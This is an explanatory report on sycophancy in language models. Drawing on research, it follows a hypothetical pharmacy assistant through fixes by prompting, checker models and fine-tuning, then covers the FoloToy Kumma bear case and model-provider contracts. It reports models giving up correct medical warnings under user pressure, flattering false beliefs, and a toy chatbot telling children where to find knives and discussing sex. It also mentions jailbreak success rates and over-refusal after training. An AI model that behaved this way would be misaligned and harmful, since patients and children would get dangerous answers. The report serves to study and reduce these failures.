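The company building the product could hide the customer's opinion from the model. Shapira and colleagues measured deference on questions that the models answered correctly when nobody had suggested an answer, so removing the suggestion would have restored the right answer. Partial measures helped much less. Telling the model that only an independent grader, not the user, would see its reply made little difference. Attributing an unsupported claim to a neutral third party reduced the claim's influence somewhat.

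Customers mix opinions with facts, so a filter that deletes "I think they're fine together" must keep "my doctor took me off warfarin last year". A mistake could remove the one fact that should change the answer. Shapira and colleagues did not test such a filter.

A second model could check the first one's reversals before the customer sees them. The best evidence for this comes from the graders Peng and colleagues used. Three models voted on whether the "doctor" had given in, and two physicians independently judged 95 of the same conversations. The panel agreed with the physicians almost perfectly, with kappa scores of 0.957 and 0.936. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) But the panel never flagged a doctor for dodging the question, which the physicians saw in 5% and 11% of conversations.

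The pharmacy's checker would have a harder job because it would have to decide whether a reversal was justified, whereas in those conversations giving in was always wrong. When the *FIGS* grader had to make finer judgments about sycophancy, its agreement with human labels on new conversations was 0.63 on a related scale, although the human labellers did not agree with one another much better.

Even an imperfect checker could be worth having. With the original prompt, the assistant abandons 180 right answers and corrects 50 wrong ones. If a checker blocked 90% of the bad reversals and mistakenly blocked 10% of the good ones, the assistant would end with 927 correct answers (900 − 18 + 45), more than with the "do not change your answer" prompt. It would also still accept 45 of the 100 valid corrections. The 90% and 10% are invented, and the firm would have to measure its own checker's rates.

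The checker should look at every reversal, even those where the assistant does not adopt the customer's view. In the tests by Manoranjan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a plausible wrong diagnosis, usually to something the patient had not suggested. A checker that looked only for agreement with the patient would have missed most of those changes.

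A cheaper option is to ask the same model to think again. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that four models giving practical advice usually failed to warn that a pattern in data may not show cause and effect. A second prompt asking them to reconsider from a causal perspective restored much of that caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest of the four, showed it in 6.7% of replies before the prompt and 73.3% after. But "please reconsider" resembles "are you sure?", the kind of message that makes models abandon correct answers, so the firm should also test the second pass for new errors. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that memory, feedback loops and other parts that help a system adapt to its user also give sycophancy more places to build up.

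For the most dangerous questions, the firm could use fixed answers written by a pharmacist. When a customer asks about warfarin and ibuprofen, the software would show the approved text instead of a reply from the model. None of the main experiments above tested this, but it should resist pressure because a customer cannot argue a fixed text into changing. Putting approved text in the model's prompt is much weaker, since Ping and colleagues found that models still dropped verified answers they had been given. Fixed answers may still fail if the software doesn't recognise a question that uses a brand name or a misspelling, or if the model contradicts the text in its next message.

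The other option for these questions is to hand the conversation to a pharmacist. The same experiments did not test this either, but their results help in deciding when to do it. Waiting for the model to express doubt would work badly, because the models that Manoranjan and colleagues tested rated nearly all their leading diagnoses 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. When a patient disagreed without naming another disease, the models abandoned between 27% and 94% of the diagnoses they had rated 5. Most changes of diagnosis came after the patient's first objection. For a serious interaction, the firm should therefore call the pharmacist as soon as a customer disputes the warning, and the pharmacy chain would need to have one available.

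## Experiments on retraining the model for a specialist use

If prompts and outside checks still leave the assistant giving in too often, the pharmacy firm can fine-tune the model on its own examples. Researchers have reduced sycophancy this way in models from several companies. But fine-tuning can also cause sycophancy. In one experiment, models fine-tuned to sound warmer also made more mistakes and agreed with more false beliefs.

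### What fine-tuning changes

For each example conversation, fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the desired reply more likely. After enough examples, the model responds differently in every conversation, without any instruction in the prompt. The firm chooses the examples but can't fully control what the model learns from them. If the sample replies are accurate and friendly and rarely contradict a customer, the model may pick up all three habits.

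Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which can mean billions of numbers. A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Where the original model uses a grid of weights W, the fine-tuned model uses

W + (α ÷ r) × BA

LoRA's add-on to a grid of model weights, W, is built from two narrower grids, B and A. Their width is r, and α sets the add-on's strength. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while an add-on of width 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The firm can remove the add-on to get the original model back exactly. To use LoRA directly, the firm needs a model whose weights it can download.

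To retrain a hosted model, a firm must use the provider's fine-tuning service. The firm uploads examples and receives a private version of the model, but not its weights. According to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, OpenAI requires at least 10 examples, suggests starting with 50, and offers the service only for GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. OpenAI then tests the retrained model in 13 safety categories, such as hate, violence and self-harm, and blocks it if it fails too often. None of the categories covers sycophancy, so an assistant that had learned to drop correct warnings could pass. OpenAI tells customers to run their own tests for their intended use.

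OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It stopped taking new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it shut out existing ones who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The rest can start training jobs until the service closes in January 2027, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini retire that same month. Microsoft will run fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, but new customers had to start by 31 March 2026.

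Other companies offer training services with fewer restrictions. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service in which customers write their own training code and decide what to reward, while the company runs the computers. A small firm starting today would probably have more freedom with a service like this, or with a downloaded model, than with OpenAI's service.

### Training that reduces sycophancy

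An early method taught models that a user's opinion is not evidence of what is true. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) took claims known to be true or false, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. To each claim they added the opinion of an invented professor who agreed or disagreed at random, so a model could do well in training only by ignoring that opinion. After this training, Google's Flan-PaLM models repeated users' opinions 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer. The larger models also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The smallest model got worse and agreed with the false sums every time.

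Wei and colleagues had to remove from their training data any statements that a model could not judge correctly on its own. If the model can't answer correctly, it can't tell when the professor is wrong, and training may only teach it to guess. The pharmacy firm should therefore train its assistant to stick to its answers about drug interactions the model already gets right, and supply the others from a database. It could do this through a provider's fine-tuning service, because the method needs only example conversations and a way to question the model beforehand.

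*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* examined the pharmacy's problem, a model that abandons a correct answer when a user doubts it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) challenged several open models with the same "Are you sure?" message that Lee later used. They then trained the models on conversations in which an assistant kept its correct answers and fixed its wrong ones.

They also looked for the parts of the model that caused the caving. Language models contain many attention heads, small components that pass information between words. The researchers ran the model on a challenge and replaced one head's activity with its activity when the user had agreed instead. If an apology became less likely, that head mattered. Only about 4% of heads had a noticeable effect, and "pinpoint tuning" trains only the most important ones. For the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the results were:

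| Training | Caving rate (%) | Score on a maths test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 33.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 15.9 | 25.3 |
| LoRA | 20.3 | 37.9 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 13.3 | 35.5 |

Full fine-tuning greatly reduced caving but damaged the model's maths, while the two lighter methods avoided that damage. Finding the right heads helped less than the table suggests, because training 64 randomly chosen heads also brought the caving rate down to about 26%. A pharmacy firm with a downloaded model could use pinpoint tuning, but LoRA is simpler and did nearly as well. The firm could not use pinpoint tuning on a hosted model, because it can't see the heads or choose which ones to train.

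The training carried over poorly to other kinds of pressure. On a separate test, in which users stated their opinions before asking a question, the pinpoint-tuned model still matched the user 81.3% of the time, compared with 83.5% before tuning. Chen and colleagues also gave no correction rate, but by Lee's formula their accuracy figures before and after the challenge, 47.0% and 47.6%, imply a rate of roughly 13% for the pinpoint-tuned model, even though the training examples had included corrections. The pharmacy firm would need examples of the objections its customers actually make, including valid ones.

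### Consistency training and steering

The methods above were tested on models that are now old. Consistency training, a more recent method, trains a model on its own answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first asked a model a plain question and recorded its answer. They then added a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and trained the model to give the same answer it had given without the hint. In a second version, they trained the model's internal activity on the hinted question to resemble its activity on the plain one.

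Both versions of the training made Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, better at avoiding the user's wrong suggestion. It did so 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after training on answers, and 80.1% after training on internal activity. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted model, already avoided the wrong suggestion 86.0% of the time and gained little, reaching 89.2% with training on answers and 86.7% with training on internal activity.

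The paper also reports a much larger change for Gemini, but on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9% after training on answers. This training also made Gemini more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. On one set of these, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

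Other kinds of training made Gemini more sycophantic. When Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, it resisted wrong suggestions only 81.4% of the time, and its general-knowledge score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. They also tried a common method that trains a model to prefer the better of two replies. This barely changed its general-knowledge score but cut its resistance to wrong suggestions to 73.0%. A firm can therefore make a strong model worse while trying to repair it.

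The user's suggestion was always wrong in this experiment, so the results don't show whether the model would still accept a correct one. This is a serious gap for a pharmacy, and Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their training might teach models to ignore too much.

The firm could train the model on answers through a provider's fine-tuning service, because this method needs only questions, hints and the model's own replies. It could train on internal activity only if it had downloaded the weights, because that method requires access to the inside of the model.

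Activation steering needs the same access but doesn't change the model's weights. As the model writes a reply, software adds a fixed adjustment to its internal activity. Pandey and colleagues calculated the adjustment for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, by subtracting its average activity after the wrong choice from its average activity after the right one. When they tested it on 45 new questions from the benchmark used in their prompt experiment, errors fell from 15 to 11.

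That is only four questions, and the kinds of error also changed. Errors in which the model preferred an emotional reply fell from seven to two, but errors in which it preferred cautious, noncommittal agreement rose from four to seven. A pharmacy might find the second kind harder to notice, since a vague reply about a dangerous combination can look responsible. The firm would also have to check the correction rate, because Lee's similar push stopped a small model from giving in but also stopped nearly all of its corrections.

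### Training that causes the defect

A product maker may fine-tune a model just to give it a suitable tone, as a pharmacy might do to reassure anxious customers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else this kind of fine-tuning changes. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style. They told GPT-4o to add reassurance, use informal language and validate the user's feelings without changing the content, according to the instructions in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

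The researchers trained five models on these replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Before the training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Afterwards, errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions and by 7.4 points on average, a relative increase of about 60%. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.)

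The warm models did worst when users most needed correcting. They made 11 points more errors than the originals when a question included a false belief, and 11.9 points more when the user expressed sadness. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject the myth, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

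Ordinary tests would have missed most of this. Only the smallest model scored lower on a standard test of general knowledge, and none of the five did clearly worse at maths or at refusing harmful requests. A firm that checked only those scores after fine-tuning would probably conclude that it had changed only the tone.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth or fine-tuning itself caused the errors by retraining three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold, direct style. Across the test conditions, these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Warmth is therefore the most likely cause, although the warm and cold replies may also have differed in other ways.

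The researchers also tested those three models without retraining them, asking for warmth in the system prompt instead. The harm was smaller and less consistent, but when users stated false beliefs, performance still fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another. A pharmacy firm that wants a warm assistant should probably try a prompt first, because a prompt is easier to test and undo than retraining.

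Ibrahim and colleagues used the same kind of access that product makers have. They trained four open models with LoRA on a server with two or three high-end processors, and trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. A small firm could therefore cause the same defect even if the model provider made no mistake. The models are now old, though, and companies with more sophisticated training may be able to combine warmth with accuracy.

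The choice of training examples may cause much of the problem. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that training for warmth made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. They report fewer jailbreaks after rewriting the users in their training conversations to be disagreeable and pairing them with warm, calming replies. They did not test sycophancy, but a pharmacy could apply the idea by training on conversations in which customers object angrily to a warning and the replies stay kind but keep the warning.

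Specialist training for purposes other than warmth can also have side effects. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor advice or insecure code, led models to behave badly on unrelated subjects. A firm could include such examples by accident, for instance by training on old customer chats without checking the answers. Good data can have side effects too. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that Thomson Reuters found simple LoRA training improved its models on the intended tasks but made them worse at others.

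### Repeating the work for each new model

Fine-tuning can change the firm's duties under the EU AI Act, and the firm has to repeat the training whenever it moves to a new model. A LoRA add-on is a set of changes to one model's weights, so it generally won't work on a different model. The firm also can't move a version trained through a provider's service. It can keep its example questions and tests.

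A firm that moves to a newer model should be wary of reusing its old example answers. Gemini's general knowledge fell after it was trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, which shows that old material can make a newer model worse. Irpan and colleagues got mixed results in their jailbreak experiments when they used answers from models only one generation older, so the age gap probably matters. Consistency training avoids this problem by collecting fresh answers from the new model each time. The firm would also need to repeat Wei and colleagues' check of what the model knows, because a new model will know different things.

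Changing models takes time even without fine-tuning. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had replaced the model in a working product in the past year, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort. The survey did not separate fine-tuned products from others, and retraining would presumably add to these times. For a pharmacy firm with a handful of engineers, a modest improvement may not justify repeating the fine-tuning every year or two.

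The firm also needs a test that it can run on any model. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its own evaluation tools and directs customers to another product, Promptfoo. If the firm keeps its questions and scoring rules in its own files, it can compare the old and new models before switching, while both are available.

### Finding the cause by comparison

The same test can help the firm find the source of a defect. The firm runs the questions and objections on the bare model, then on the model with the system prompt, then on the fine-tuned model with the prompt, which is the finished product. If the bare model already gives in to objections often, the cause is probably upstream. If giving in becomes much more common at a later step, the firm should look first at what it added there.

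Suppose the pharmacy firm has fine-tuned its assistant on friendly conversations and written a prompt telling it to reassure customers. The firm picks 500 questions about drug interactions that every version answers correctly at first, then challenges each answer. The bare model abandons its correct answer on 12% of them, the model with only the prompt on 14%, and the finished product, with both the prompt and the fine-tuning, on 31%. The two-point difference could be chance, since two versions with the same true rate could easily differ by four points in a test of this size. The 17-point increase is far too large for that, so fine-tuning looks like the cause.

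But the firm has not yet tested the fine-tuned model without the prompt. It does so, and gets 15%:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12% | 14% |
| Fine-tuned model | 15% | 31% |

Now fine-tuning alone adds 3 points to the caving rate and the prompt alone adds 2, but together they add 19, so 14 points appear only when the two are combined. Perhaps the fine-tuned model has learned to comfort people by agreeing with them, and the prompt triggers that habit in almost every conversation. If the firm had tested fine-tuning first and then added the prompt, it would have seen the caving rate rise from 15% to 31% and blamed the prompt.

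In a case like this, neither the fine-tuning nor the prompt is the sole cause. If different contractors had produced them, each could truthfully say that its work did little harm by itself. It is easier to choose a repair than to assign blame, because removing either one brings the caving rate back to about 15%. The firm would probably rewrite the prompt first, since that costs less than retraining. If the fine-tuned model had caved 29% of the time without the prompt, rewriting the prompt would hardly have helped.

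The firm should compare correction rates in the same way, using questions that the assistant first gets wrong. If fine-tuning is the cause, the firm can adapt Ibrahim and colleagues' cold-training comparison by training another version on the same conversations in a neutral style and checking whether it still caves.

Testing every combination of the prompt, fine-tuning, document retrieval, a limit on reply length and an output check takes 32 runs, and each further layer doubles that number. Removing one layer at a time from the finished product takes only six runs, including one of the full product. This shows which single removal would help, but it can miss the cause of a defect that either of two layers would produce alone, because removing only one of them leaves the defect in place.

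With a hosted model, even the "bare" version includes any instructions and filters the provider has added, so the test can't separate their effects from those of the provider's training. The pharmacy chain can test only the finished assistant unless the firm shares its system prompt and gives access to the fine-tuned model.

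## A talking toy withdrawn from sale: FoloToy's Kumma bear

In November 2025, a US consumer group reported that a teddy bear called Kumma would tell users where to find knives and matches and talk about sex in detail. FoloToy, a toy company in Singapore, sold the bear for $99. It had a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection to a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o by default, though owners could choose another model through FoloToy's website. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models and FoloToy stopped sales of all its toys, but the bear was back on sale eleven days after the report.

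### What the testers found

The US PIRG Education Fund publishes an annual report on unsafe toys. For the 40th edition, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), researchers bought four talking toys. One, Robot MINI, could not hold an internet connection long enough to test. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also looked at privacy, parental controls and tactics for keeping children playing. When a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if the user left, it replied that it would be very sad.

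| | Curio's Grok (a plush rocket) | Miko 3 (a small robot) | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $99 | $199 | $99 |
| Age setting during tests | 5 | 5 | None available |
| Objects it helped to find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags |
| Adult topics, short conversations | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the user to an adult | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
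| Adult topics, long conversations | Kept to its limits | Remembered too little for a long conversation | Discussed sex in detail |

Kumma's answers about dangerous objects mixed help with caution. It suggested looking for knives in a kitchen drawer or a knife block, then told the user to ask an adult. It also explained step by step how to light a match, but that answer came from Mistral Large, another provider's model, which the researchers had selected instead of GPT-4o.

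The sexual conversations took place when Kumma was running on GPT-4o. In one, the researchers talked about the cartoon Peppa Pig and innocent activities for a date, then mentioned "kink". Kumma explained the term, listed several sexual practices when asked for examples, and asked which the user would find most fun. In other conversations, it became more graphic and raised sexual scenarios that the researchers had not mentioned, including some between teachers and students.

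Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to use such a word. They also present the answers as samples, because the toys sometimes answered the same question differently. Their tests show that the bear could fail badly, but not how often it would do so with a real child.

OpenAI had already acknowledged part of the problem in August 2025, when it said that its models' safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A product maker can limit that weakness through design. Miko 3, for example, usually treated each question as if it were the first, which made it a duller companion but gave a user little chance to lead it gradually towards an adult topic.

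### Withdrawal, suspension and return to sale

PIRG published its report on 13 November. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies (Landymore, *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*). FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then suspended sales of its whole range. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company was conducting an internal safety audit (CP24, *Sales of AI enabled teddy bear suspended*, 2025).

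OpenAI told NPR that its policies forbid any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18, and that it monitors and enforces them (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*). It announced no change to GPT-4o. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, it did not disclose the terms of the suspension.

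FoloToy announced on 24 November that it was resuming sales. It said publicly that it had upgraded its content filters and deployed stronger safety rules through its cloud system. It also pointed out that it was the only one of the three companies named by PIRG to suspend sales, according to MustShareNews' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*. No regulator had ordered the suspension. Murray and colleagues note that nearly all US toy recalls are voluntary, and that the Consumer Product Safety Commission does not automatically have the power to order one.

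Pausing sales doesn't affect bears that children already own. Unlike a fix for lead paint, the cloud update could reach those bears without anyone sending them back, so it was potentially more useful than the pause.

### Which model the bear used afterwards

News reports disagreed about which AI the relaunched bear used. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported, citing FoloToy's website, that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. South China Morning Post's *Singapore firm’s AI teddy bear returns after raising eyebrows over sex fetishes* reported the same. But Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of GPT-5.1 in the menu where owners choose a model, and inferred that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy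 replied to questions about this.

Both observations could be accurate, since the bear could run on Coze by default and offer other models in the menu. When PIRG later asked OpenAI, it replied that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore writes in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, an article on PIRG's March 2026 report, that FoloToy was still claiming to offer GPT-5.1 at the time. FoloToy may have advertised a model it could not use, or it may have regained access through an account under another name. In *Building AI Toys for Families*, FoloToy names no supplier and writes that its toys do not rely on any single provider by default.

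The relaunched bear probably ran on Coze by default, and OpenAI probably did not knowingly restore access. It is unclear which model generated the replies when an owner selected GPT-5.1.

When PIRG tested Kumma again in December 2025, the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks. FoloToy quotes PIRG as calling the toy "better behaved". But FoloToy had changed its filters and probably its default model at about the same time, so the retest can't show which change worked. FoloToy could find out by testing each change separately, as the pharmacy firm would with its prompt and fine-tuning.

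Changing supplier was easy for FoloToy, whose customers could already switch models from a menu. But switching alone is an unreliable fix, because the new model may have the same weakness or a different one. Kumma's most detailed instructions about matches came from the alternative to GPT-4o. FoloToy now claims that its own safety rules apply to every model, which is a better approach if the rules work.

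### The maker's choice and the provider's checks

One reading of the case is that FoloToy put a model suited to adults into a child's toy. Much of what Kumma told the researchers about sex would have been an ordinary answer to an adult's question. FoloToy chose to make the product for children, and it gave the bear no age setting.

Comparison with other toys supports this reading. Murray and colleagues believe that at least three of the four toys they bought rely partly on some version of ChatGPT. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, yet its rocket stayed within its limits in long conversations. This is only moderate evidence, because Curio does not disclose which model it uses or for what purpose. Two other facts count against FoloToy. Kumma gave unsuitable answers on models from two providers, and the company improved the bear without any announced repair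 to GPT-4o.

FoloToy's original system prompt would help settle how much blame OpenAI shares. If the prompt told GPT-4o that it was talking to a young child, the model failed to act on an important fact. If the prompt described only a friendly bear, the model had much less reason to refuse. In a February 2026 letter, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked FoloToy exactly how it adapts models for children and why its safeguards had failed (U.S. Senate, 2026). FoloToy had told them that the German company TÜV Rheinland helps test its products, and they asked whether that company had ever tested an AI product.

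The other reading is that OpenAI sold access without checking how FoloToy would use it. OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, but it let toy companies build on them and expected those companies to keep children safe. OpenAI offered tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not tell whether developers had to use them.

PIRG examined these checks for its March 2026 report by signing up as a developer. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, according to Landymore. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG would use the model or whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating a teddy bear on each of three platforms, in less than 15 minutes each time. One of the platforms was Anthropic's, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, so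 Anthropic's questions did not prevent PIRG from building the chatbot.

A sign-up form is a weak check because a developer can lie or later change its plans. Monitoring should catch more, because the provider of a hosted model receives the product's instructions and conversations on its own systems, and instructions for a talking teddy bear should be fairly easy to recognise. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors for violations, but it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG published its findings, which suggests that the monitoring missed the bear or that nobody acted on the results.

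Each reading identifies a real failure. FoloToy was better placed to repair the toy, and did so quickly. OpenAI was better placed to notice that a toy company was using a model OpenAI considered unsuitable for young children, and to ask for evidence of testing before children used the product. OpenAI suspended FoloToy too late for such a check. The suspension may have pushed FoloToy to act, but it didn't change GPT-4o for other toys, and FoloToy could replace OpenAI within days. OpenAI could have helped every product maker by making the model's safeguards last through long conversations.

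### Later tests, shop bans and new laws

FoloToy's repair appears to have lasted. When PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Another maker, Alilo, markets a talking bunny for children as young as three. It promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after PIRG criticised the toy in December 2025, but the bunny gave sexually explicit answers again in 2026.

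A third toy PIRG tested, the GoLabs AI Panda, listed ten places to find knives around the house. Like Kumma's a year earlier, the panda's and the bunny's safeguards weakened as conversations went on. Common Sense Media (2026) also tested AI toys and judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children, although every toy had some safeguards.

Providers' rules on children's products vary, and a strict rule does not guarantee compliance. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys that sellers claimed used Gemini. OpenAI still allowed several toymakers to use its models in early 2026. It was more cautious in its own partnership with Mattel, saying in 2025 that the first products would not be for children under 13.

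Relying on the maker also fails when nobody can identify it. In November 2026, the BBC tested a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a message about self-harm. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody could find out who makes the toy. A shop can still remove such a toy, and a model provider can cut off the toy's access if the provider can identify the account.

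On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon first replied that sellers must follow applicable laws. Ten days later, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported that the company was removing many AI toys and introducing strict screening for new ones. In Britain, the government and both marketplaces were investigating a toy bunny that had given sexualised answers. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported that it was one of at least 28 chatbot toys on sale there with no evidence of safety testing.

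Few laws specifically address these toys. US toymakers must already meet physical safety standards and protect children's data, but those rules do not require testing what a toy tells a child. California will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen has drafted a model bill that would go further and ban all AI toys, according to its *AI is not a Toy*. Campaigners were still urging states to pass bans on 3 December 2026, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

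If regulators banned sales, they would not have to decide whether the maker or the provider should repair a toy. A ban would also treat a repaired toy like Kumma the same as one that still fails. An age limit may be hard to enforce. Many of the AI toys that campaigners found on Amazon's US site had listings that advertised them for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18.

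## What the contracts between model providers and product makers say

OpenAI's standard contract lets it suspend a customer that breaks its policies, and it cited a policy violation when it cut off FoloToy. Product makers get much less in return. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises in its standard terms to repair a behavioral defect or to answer an ordinary report of one. The closest term to a repair promise is OpenAI's commitment that its service will match its documentation. On answering reports, the closest is Anthropic's commitment to respond to formal disputes.

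OpenAI's current Services Agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms. In ConductAtlas's captures from July and August, the wording on defects, lost profits and the right to leave the agreement matches the May 2025 version. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from 17 June 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to them by October 2026. Both companies revised their separate usage policies in November 2026.

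| | OpenAI, May 2025 version | Anthropic, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | The service matches its documentation "in all material respects" | None |
| Who checks that replies suit the product | The customer | The customer |
| Outside claims the provider covers | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Limit on what the provider owes | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees |
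| Formal disputes | 60 days of informal talks, then arbitration | A "timely" response and 45 days of talks, then arbitration |

### What would count as a broken promise

Under OpenAI's contract, the pharmacy firm's best argument relies on the documentation. OpenAI does not guarantee "that defects will be corrected", but the May 2025 version makes that disclaimer subject to the promise about documentation, which covers OpenAI's public documentation. The firm could argue that a model that drops a correct warning when a customer objects does not conform to the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy.

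OpenAI could fairly respond that the Model Spec sets out goals, while "documentation" more naturally means technical instructions for using the service. The agreement also does not guarantee accurate output, and it makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether output suits the customer's needs. The firm would have a much better case if OpenAI had published a specific figure, such as a caving rate, and the model had performed much worse.

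Even if the customer wins the argument, it might not get a repair. Either side may end the contract if the other commits a material breach and doesn't cure it within 30 days of written notice. OpenAI would then have a reason to fix the model, but it could let a small customer leave instead.

Anthropic promises the firm even less. It warrants only that it is authorised to enter the contract and that doing so breaks none of its corporate rules. It provides its service and the model's replies "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or error-free.

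Disclaimers like these are common in software. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026) counts similar clauses on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks, including Netflix. But a wrong answer about warfarin does much more damage than a film that buffers. OpenAI's clause predates the GPT-4o episode, since it already appeared in the company's *Business Terms*, an earlier version of the contract.

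A guarantee of uptime, the share of time a service is running, would not cover behavioral defects, and the standard terms don't include such a guarantee. Anthropic disclaims uninterrupted service, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement sets no uptime target, so a customer who wants a guarantee has to get it in a separate document.

Protection is even weaker for models that a provider labels as previews or betas. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* list Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview and place it under Google's terms for unfinished products. An older version of those terms, quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*, excluded previews from any service-level promise and from Google's cover for legal claims. Product makers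 therefore have reason to check a model's label as well as its test scores.

A product maker that buys model access through a cloud company has an additional contract but is still responsible for testing. Amazon hosts and manages Claude on its Bedrock service. In its service terms, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for that platform and warns that changes to it may affect the customer. Anthropic also generally cannot see conversations on Bedrock, so the pharmacy firm would itself have to supply evidence of a defect. In its terms for customers buying Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) made the customer responsible for evaluating replies, using the same wording as in its direct contract.

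A firm that downloads an open model usually gets no promises from the developer. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that provides the model "as is" and leaves the user to decide whether it is suitable. The firm may offer its own customers a warranty, but only on its own behalf. But OpenAI can't switch off or retire the firm's copy.

### When the provider changes the model

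OpenAI may update its services without asking the customer. If an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract on 30 days' written notice.

This right would probably not have helped anyone in April 2025. The five days start only when the customer receives a notice, and OpenAI would have had no reason to send one because it thought the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was an improvement. It's also unclear whether a model that flatters users more has lost any "functionality". Even with a notice, a small firm would struggle to test the new version against the old one and choose another supplier in that time.

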